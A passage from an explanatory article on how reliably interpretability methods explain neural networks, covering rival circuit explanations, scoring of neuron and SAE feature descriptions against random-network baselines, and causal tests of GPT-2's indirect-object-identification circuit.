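These counts overstate the disagreement, because some of the competing explanations barely differ. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR and found that four had perfect placements. Two of those four can use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's "on" state counts as 1 or 0. Some of the circuit interpretations differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs it never receives. But many other disagreements are real, such as whether a neuron detects "not both" or "neither".

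Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. The true figures for circuits are higher, because the search skipped the densest circuits to save time. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement of an algorithm.

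Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for those gates, although the effect levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to hope that language models, which do a vast number of tasks with the same weights, also have fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues could not count explanations in anything so large. The closest they came was a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers alone, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 working circuits.

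### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers have since found rival circuits in language models by deliberately searching for them. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 on a standard task called indirect object identification, in which the model is given text such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They searched for a circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each got every answer right with all other connections set to zero. After twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

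But Chen and colleagues found that three of those few connections were enough to get 86.7% of the answers right. When they barred the search from using any of the three, it found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the whole task, though it did find accurate circuits once they split the task into its two sentence patterns.

Different connections can also carry out the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt, and the researchers ran the circuit search separately on common and rare tokens. The search produced 75 circuits, which differed between common and rare tokens, but the models appeared to use the same mechanism for both. Connections picked for one kind of token also helped with the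 others, and swapping activations between common and rare tokens did not hurt performance. In every model above 70 million weights, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. When the researchers tested their method on small transformers that followed two different rules, it detected the difference.

Makou and colleagues conclude that a search algorithm picks one of many equivalent circuits, partly by accident. Chen and colleagues call their circuits distinct mechanisms, but their main evidence is that the connections differ. This shows that the wiring is not identifiable, but not that GPT-2 has several algorithms for the task.

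Different groups of neurons can also account for the same behavior. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three models of one to two billion weights on two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (France) to the final one (Paris). He tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce this preference without the other.

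### When the translation can be anything

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear translations between network and algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that limit. They proved that any algorithm that gives the right answers then matches any network perfectly, under five conditions:

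- The possible inputs are countable, as all possible texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network is big enough to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition is important because if every input produces different activations, those activations identify the input. A complicated enough translation can then perform the algorithm itself, by recovering the input from the activations, working out the algorithm's intermediate steps, and choosing activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm predicts after a swap.

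Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such translations in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, when they used rotations as the translation, the steps of the natural algorithm seemed much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. When they used a small reversible neural network instead, the difference disappeared. This kind of translation also reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

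Sutter and colleagues then studied the task with Mary and John, using Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights and a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer translation its IIA was close to 100% before training began and throughout training. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them, and did so more accurately before training than after it.

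The networks with random weights serve as null models. If one of them scores almost perfectly on a test, a perfect score on that test is not evidence of a mechanism. These experiments also go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

With rotations, IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as a researcher would hope. The claim that a network implements an algorithm therefore depends heavily on which translations are allowed. This creates the dilemma in the paper's title. Researchers who allow only linear translations are assuming that networks encode information linearly, in directions or flat subspaces of the activations, so their experiments can't confirm that assumption. If they drop it, they have no principled way to decide how complicated a translation may be.

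The linearity assumption may well be true of most variables in language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues are less confident and cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, if the definition is loose enough. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even under a bizarre translation, because the translation would still let a researcher control the network. But they don't think all such claims explain much. They think a good explanation should also predict what happens on new kinds of input.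 For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results, she should be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

The results of Sutter and colleagues support this criterion. Their translations worked on new sentences, but IIA was low when they tested one on sentences with names that were not in its training data. Ordinary held-out data would not have exposed this problem.

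### What to do about rival explanations

People may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two versions of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, it may not matter that another explanation would too.

This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations give the same answers in the cases people care about. The two XOR recipes give the same output for every input but predict different results when someone changes U, so an engineer who wants to edit the network needs to know which is more accurate.

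Researchers who want a single explanation can add criteria. Simplicity, the obvious choice, did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, who doubt that one extra node is reason enough to reject an explanation. They see more promise in stricter forms of causal abstraction, which require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving anything out. They also recommend checking an explanation against several different criteria, but accept that a single explanation may be unachievable.

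Another option is to keep the present tests but say openly what they take for granted. In May 2026, Lin and Liu, in *Position*, proposed that authors who use causal language should:

1. say in the abstract whether they are claiming a cause or only an association;
2. name the strategy that supports any causal claim;
3. list their assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each;
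4. for each core assumption, give a test that could refute it, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it;
5. discuss how their conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

Lin and Liu borrowed this practice from econometrics, where researchers have to state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Their complaint is that "validation is not identification". A score such as IIA measures what happened when researchers intervened, but doesn't explain why that result points to one mechanism instead of another. Activation patching, for example, relies on the assumption that the patch doesn't act through a normally dormant pathway, but later work showed that it sometimes can.

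Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Even so, the 12 neurons carried little information about the particular city, because they had nearly the same values whatever the question. When he gave them their values from questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed.

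Lin and Liu looked for this problem in ten papers, including several of the field's best known. None had a section on identification assumptions, and none included a test that could have refuted one. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, and only one person classified them, so we can't infer from these figures how common the practice is across the field.

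They also had two people classify 30 papers. Again, the readers recorded no sections on assumptions. They counted between 19 and 26 papers that substituted validation for identification, depending on how disagreements were settled. This larger survey is weaker evidence because the readers saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles, and a section on assumptions would normally be in the body of a paper. The readers also agreed on how to classify the disclosure of assumptions in only 57% of cases.

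Some researchers may object that interpretability is engineering and does not need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rules would not apply to papers that make no causal claims. They are more concerned that authors would fill the new section with boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the assumptions and tests are substantive. In a paper that used distributed alignment search, one assumption would be that the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Authors could partly test this assumption by repeating the search with a more flexible translation, and by running both versions of the search on the same network with random weights.

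## Testing what a neuron or feature is said to represent

An explanation of a circuit usually depends on descriptions of its parts, such as "this neuron responds to French". Researchers can check such a description against a network's activations in several ways. False descriptions have passed each of these checks, often because of how the researchers chose the inputs or because they had nothing to compare the result with.

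### Reading the strongest examples

The simplest check is whether the inputs that most activate a unit fit its description. Experiments on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, show that this check can mislead. BERT's final layer summarizes each sentence as 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) called each of these numbers a neuron, although they are part of the layer's output, not entries inside an MLP. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections of text through the model, then read the sentences that gave a neuron its highest values.

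The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who had only the Quora questions could have reported a "song meaning" neuron, and the top examples would have supported that label.

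Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Two people examined each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, from a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or from a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. Because random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, a convincing pattern is weak evidence of what a neuron represents.

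Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentence that lies farthest along any direction tends to have neighbours on the same topic that also lie far along it. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so each has its own cluster at the far end of a direction. People are also quick to see patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

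"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" recommends testing a description on several datasets. It also looks beyond the strongest activations by sorting sentences into five groups, from a neuron's lowest values to its highest, and counting how often a given word appears in each. If the word becomes steadily more common or steadily rarer across all five groups, the neuron tracks something connected with that word over its whole range. Five groups in random order would show such a trend 1.7% of the time. Within a single dataset, between 23% and 30% of the pairs of neurons and words showed one, but only 1.9% did in all four datasets. That is still far more than the roughly one pair in 13 million expected by chance if the datasets were independent. Some of BERT's neurons therefore seem to have a stable meaning, but more than nine in ten of the trends in any one dataset did not hold in all the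 others.

### Too broad or too narrow

A unit may be inactive on inputs that match its description, or active on inputs that don't. Two standard measures separate these errors. Precision is the share of matching inputs that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating inputs that match the description.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active only on pets. They score four descriptions of it on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

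| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. Only this last measure ranks "pet" above every other description.

Checking a description against the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly measures only recall. If all those inputs are pictures of animals, "animal" gets a perfect score, even if the neuron doesn't respond to many other animals. Some researchers instead produce new inputs that fit the description and check that the neuron responds. This measures only precision, so "dog" would pass even if the neuron also responds to other animals. "Cats" would likewise pass as a description of the famous neuron that responded to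 both cats and cars, because the test wouldn't include cars. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), most studies that use human raters still ask only whether a description matches the strongest examples.

### Predicting activations from a description

Nobody could read examples for every neuron in a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4, at the time OpenAI's most capable model. GPT-4 first read some texts, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a short description. It then tried to predict the neuron's activations on a set of texts from the description alone, a step known as simulation. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones:

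score = Σ (a − average a)(p − average p) ÷ √[ Σ (a − average a)² × Σ (p − average p)² ]

Here *a* is the real activation on a token, *p* is the prediction, and Σ means a sum over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real values, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to them. Suppose the description is "words about winter weather" and the test has four tokens:

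| Token | Real activation | Prediction | Real minus average | Prediction minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 8 | 10 | +4 | +5 |
| rain | 6 | 5 | +2 | 0 |
| cold | 2 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 | −4 | −5 |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the products gives 40. The squares of the numbers in each column add up to 40 and 50, so the score is 40 ÷ √(40 × 50), or 0.89.

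The team scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said when announcing the work that the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring description captures only a correlation and might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Even on familiar text, a description can score highly despite a large error, because of how the researchers chose the test texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) explains that each score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random. If a neuron is active only on "2000" but is described as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001", the five strongest excerpts all contain "2000", as predicted. The error will show only if one of the five random excerpts contains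 "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance of that is about 0.5%, so the false description gets a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

The same description would score worse on a large random sample of excerpts. If "2000" and "2001" each appear in one excerpt in 1,000, and never in the same one, the correlation between the predicted and actual activations is about 0.71. But a random sample needs thousands of excerpts to include even a few with either year, and simulating activations on all of them takes a lot of compute, so researchers oversample the excerpts with the strongest activations.

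Huang and colleagues looked for both errors in 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64, meaning that the neurons were inactive on about a third of what their descriptions covered. Recall averaged 0.50, meaning that half of what activated the neurons fell outside their descriptions. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday" in another sentence. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

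These were among the best-scoring 0.6% of the neurons. Among them, higher GPT-4 scores were not associated with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1), although the narrow range of scores, from 0.8 to 1, made a strong correlation less likely. The descriptions still had some value, since the combined measure of precision and recall fell from 0.56 to zero when Huang and colleagues paired neurons with descriptions at random.

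Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scoring methods. They took units with known labels and either deleted half the labels at random or added as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound score should drop in both cases. Correlation over a uniform sample of inputs dropped for more than 99% of units in both tests. When half the sample came from the strongest activations, it dropped for 88% of units with deleted labels and for only 60% with false labels added. Oversampling strong activations therefore mainly makes it harder to detect descriptions that are too broad. Of the 18 measures they tried, five passed, including plain correlation and the overlap measure from the pets example. Most of the others failed because they work poorly for rare concepts, which is a serious fault because researchers design SAE units to be active rarely.

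Newer scoring methods fix part of this. In fuzzing, a language model is given a description and a text with some tokens highlighted, and judges whether those tokens should activate the unit. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, describes a version that uses examples of weak, middling and strong activations, which tests the description over the unit's whole range. But the inactive examples are random, so few of them will be near misses like "2001", which a tester has to look for on purpose. OpenAI found that scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions based on the neuron's activations on them.

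These tests rely only on observing the network. A unit can match its description perfectly and still have no effect on the output, and only an intervention can show whether it has one.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A score of 0.8 means little without a null model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used networks with random weights as theirs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on several altered copies of each:

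- In one copy, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into its starting list of numbers.
- A third was the model as it stood before any training.
- As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

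The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest model, the trained and random networks' scores overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference with a one-layer transformer. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so this kind of score was least informative on the largest models tested, where researchers most need automated scoring.

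The random networks' features were simpler, however. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract ideas, but it tended to stay low in the random networks. A typical feature there was active on a single token, such as "tasks" or "small", whatever the context.

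One feature in a random network was active on the letters "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. The language model described it as nouns or adjectives in various contexts, "often possessing relevance to the surrounding text", a description so broad that almost no English text could refute it.

One defence of SAEs is that the structure they found in random networks was real. A random network still receives real text and can preserve its structure. Suppose an activation *x* is a sum of a few word features, so that *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and *z* is a list of mostly zeros recording which features are present. Multiplying by any matrix of weights *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but leaves *z* the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. Experiments on artificial data suggested that random layers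 with a nonlinear function can also make such structure more pronounced, though Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results.

So a "tasks" feature in a random network can be real. But the experiment shows that a high average score isn't enough to conclude that the SAE has found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may well capture more from trained transformers than from random ones, and their entropy results suggest that they do.

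### SAEs that have learned little

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Each SAE unit has two sets of weights. One determines when the unit is active, and the other, called its direction, is what the unit adds to the rebuilt activations when active. In some versions they fixed one of these sets at random values, and in another they let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They compared these versions with ordinary SAEs, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights.

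| SAE | Variation rebuilt | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Activation weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The first results column gives the share of variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing measures how well the single best unit predicts a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing the SAE's units can make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. On automatically written descriptions, the SAE whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

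Korznikov and colleagues' summary that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is slightly overstated. They use the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline matches the trained SAEs on every measure. In their significance tests over several models and layers, the trained SAE was reliably better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows them to turn by up to about 37 degrees. A direction that turns that far can reach a similarity of 0.6 with an initially unrelated feature. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, or about 18 degrees, the editing score fell only to 0.68, which still supports their main point that an SAE can do well on these measures while most of each direction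 is random.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones an SAE found. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

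Small differences between scores may also be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. Its description score averaged 0.839, and he calculated that two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.88 and 0.90 is barely larger than that, and Korznikov and colleagues ran that comparison only once. Chanin also scored SAEs at different points in training. Under some settings, two of the standard benchmarks gave lower scores the longer an SAE trained.

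### The dead salmon

In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability research now produces similar false findings.

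The salmon's apparent brain activity came from running many tests without correcting for their number. Researchers divide a brain scan into many small blocks and test each one. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise will produce about 500 false alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Likewise, a researcher who tested all 73,728 units of one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs for a link with some concept, at the 5% level, should expect about 3,700 hits even if no unit was related to the concept.

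Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main patterns of variation in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicted this better than chance on reviews it had not seen. They also list published cases in which saliency maps, SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction gave plausible explanations of random networks.

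The comparison with the salmon is only partly fair. The salmon saw nothing, so any signal in its brain was noise, and correcting for the number of tests removes it. The random BERT received the reviews. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and a random network can preserve that difference. A probe that succeeds on new reviews has therefore probably found real information, which no correction for multiple tests would remove. But its success doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment or used the information.

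Comparing the trained network with random ones addresses that mistake. A researcher can apply the same method to many copies of the network with random weights and calculate:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random copies)

If none of 99 random copies does as well as the trained network, p is 0.01. When Méloux and colleagues applied this kind of test to probes, some discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller. They still call beating a random network "a very low bar", because it shows that training made a difference but not that the explanation is right.

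Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how they will measure a wrong answer. The best explanation is then the one with the lowest average error:

error of an explanation = average, over the questions, of the distance between its answer and the network's

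For the neuron that is active only on "2000", researchers could ask whether it is active on each of a set of texts. If no text contains "2001", the descriptions "2000" and "2000 and 2001" have the same error, and researchers should report both. A single text with "2001" would distinguish them. Under this proposal, researchers choose what they want explained, and the data then determine which explanations do best.

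The result should come with a margin of error because it is estimated from a sample. If a unit is active on 18 of 20 test phrases that fit its description, the estimated precision is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to combine results across studies and to register their analyses in advance, a practice that spread in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate.

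They describe the framework as tentative, and it does not specify which questions researchers should ask. A margin of error applies only to the kind of input sampled. Testing the "song meaning" description of BERT's neuron 221 on thousands of Quora questions could produce a very narrow interval, but it would not show what the neuron does on Wikipedia text.

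## Testing what a circuit is said to cause

A circuit is a claim about causes, so researchers test it by changing parts of the network and watching the output. Many have practised on indirect object identification, in which a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this. Researchers still use the task, which is simple enough to score automatically. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because so much earlier work on the circuit was available for comparison.

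GPT-2 gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference:

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

When the logit difference is zero, the two names are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in favour of "Mary" by about 2.7. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name, and the model gave the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

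### Finding the circuit

To find out whether an attention head matters, a researcher can patch it:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John and record the logit difference, say 3.5.
2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
3. Run the first sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own.
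4. Record the new logit difference. If it is 2.0, the replacement cost the model 1.5.

The second sentence has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the patch removes information about the repetition from the head's output and leaves most of the rest. Wang and colleagues used a different replacement to ablate the head, swapping its output for its average over many three-name sentences.

An ordinary patch can't distinguish a head that writes the answer from one that influences other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, in which the replacement reaches only chosen parts of the network. They started with the heads that directly affected the logits, then looked for the heads that affected those, and so on back through the model. They ended up with 26 heads, most of which fit a three-step method:

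- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) bring this information to the last token, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads draw on the name that is left and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues separately tested whether name-mover heads copy names. When they simulated one of these heads attending only to a single name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found two heads that lowered the score of the right name, and speculated that these make the model less confident so that it is penalized less for mistakes.

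### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, that do the same job. Either one alone gives a logit difference of 4, and so do both together. A third part, Z, does nothing.

| Parts switched on | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A, B and Z (the whole model) | 4 |
| A alone | 4 |
| B alone | 4 |
| Z alone | 0 |

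A researcher who proposes A as the circuit will find that it is perfectly faithful in Wang and colleagues' sense, because it scores the same as the whole model. (They use the word only for outputs, so this is behavioural faithfulness.) But the circuit isn't complete. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the researcher switches off the same parts in both:

incompleteness = | score of the circuit without those parts − score of the model without those parts |

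With A switched off, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4, so the incompleteness is 4. Adding B fixes this.

Minimality means that the circuit has no useless parts. Removing only B from a circuit of A and B doesn't change the score, which would make B look useless, so Wang and colleagues let the researcher switch off other parts first. With A off, removing B lowers the score from 4 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. Removing Z doesn't change the score, whichever other parts are off.

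The GPT-2 circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, and every head in it passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. Wang and colleagues tested completeness by switching off the same heads in the circuit and the model. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or made up a whole group, such as the name movers. But a search for the worst set found one with an incompleteness of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. A simpler circuit that left out two of the seven groups of heads was closer to the model's score than the full circuit (a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46), but it was easier to show that it was incomplete, so choosing circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

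The explanation did lead to a successful new prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence in the middle about Mary having a good day, so that both names appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

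### When other parts take over

Name movers write the answer, but when Wang and colleagues switched them all off, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had started copying the name instead. A researcher who had tried only this ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. The backups may result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

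### The replacement value and the measure

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing activation. Suppose a head outputs 10 if the repeated name came first in the sentence and 12 if it came second, and a later part of the model subtracts 11 and uses the sign of the result. Setting the head's output to zero leaves −11, which is far outside the usual range and may disrupt computations unrelated to names. Replacing the output with its average, 11, leaves 0, which never normally occurs. Replacing it with the head's output on a random other sentence leaves −1 or +1, which are both normal values but no longer depend on the original sentence.

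Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends this last option, called resampling, because researchers usually want to know whether the information in an activation matters, not whether the network still works when given an unusual value. But resampling can be misleading too. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with the key words changed. On the Mary and John task, removing the circuit then did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros as the replacement.

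The same patch can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. In a GPT-2 experiment in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), one patch cut the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues count that as a failure in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that if a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers it to 50.25%, the logit difference halves although nothing important has changed. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their paper that circuits often spread a signal over several parts, so one part that moves the model halfway is significant.

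Wu and colleagues' example doesn't describe GPT-2 well, since GPT-2 starts with odds of about 35 to 1 and the patch would lower them to roughly 7 to 1. That is a real effect, but a reader who saw only the 46.7% might assume that the patch often changed the answer. Researchers should report both the percentage and the odds.

### The subspace illusion

The disputed patch changed the activations only along a single direction. Researchers use such patches because they expect networks to represent many features as directions. Makelov and colleagues showed how such a patch can have the expected effect on the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

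They give the example of a tiny network that copies its input to its output. It has three hidden units, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third:

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along units 1 and 2 together | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and unit 2 could affect the output but is zero on every input. A researcher then patches along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The two runs differ along this direction because of unit 1, and the patch spreads that difference over both units. This makes unit 2 nonzero and changes the output to 5, as it would if the direction were where the network stores its input.

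An MLP can have many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions cannot affect the output. Makelov and colleagues picked an MLP between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction the model uses to represent which name came first, first in the MLP and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the wrong name has the higher logit.

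| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect was not evidence of anything the MLP had learned.

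Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They applied the same check to unit 3 in the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Lowering unit 2 by 1 and raising unit 3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged, so the direction of unit 3 also has a disconnected part. Without that part, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the right answer. Wu and colleagues think such cases are facts about how networks spread information over many units.

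Wu and colleagues are right that the check can reject a genuine direction. Makelov and colleagues say that the roles of the three units are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange them, but argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Despite the argument over the word, the two teams agree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, got similar results, and concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the order of the names. Someone who saw the patch along one direction succeed, and did not also patch the whole component, could easily have concluded the opposite.

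### A chip that people already understand

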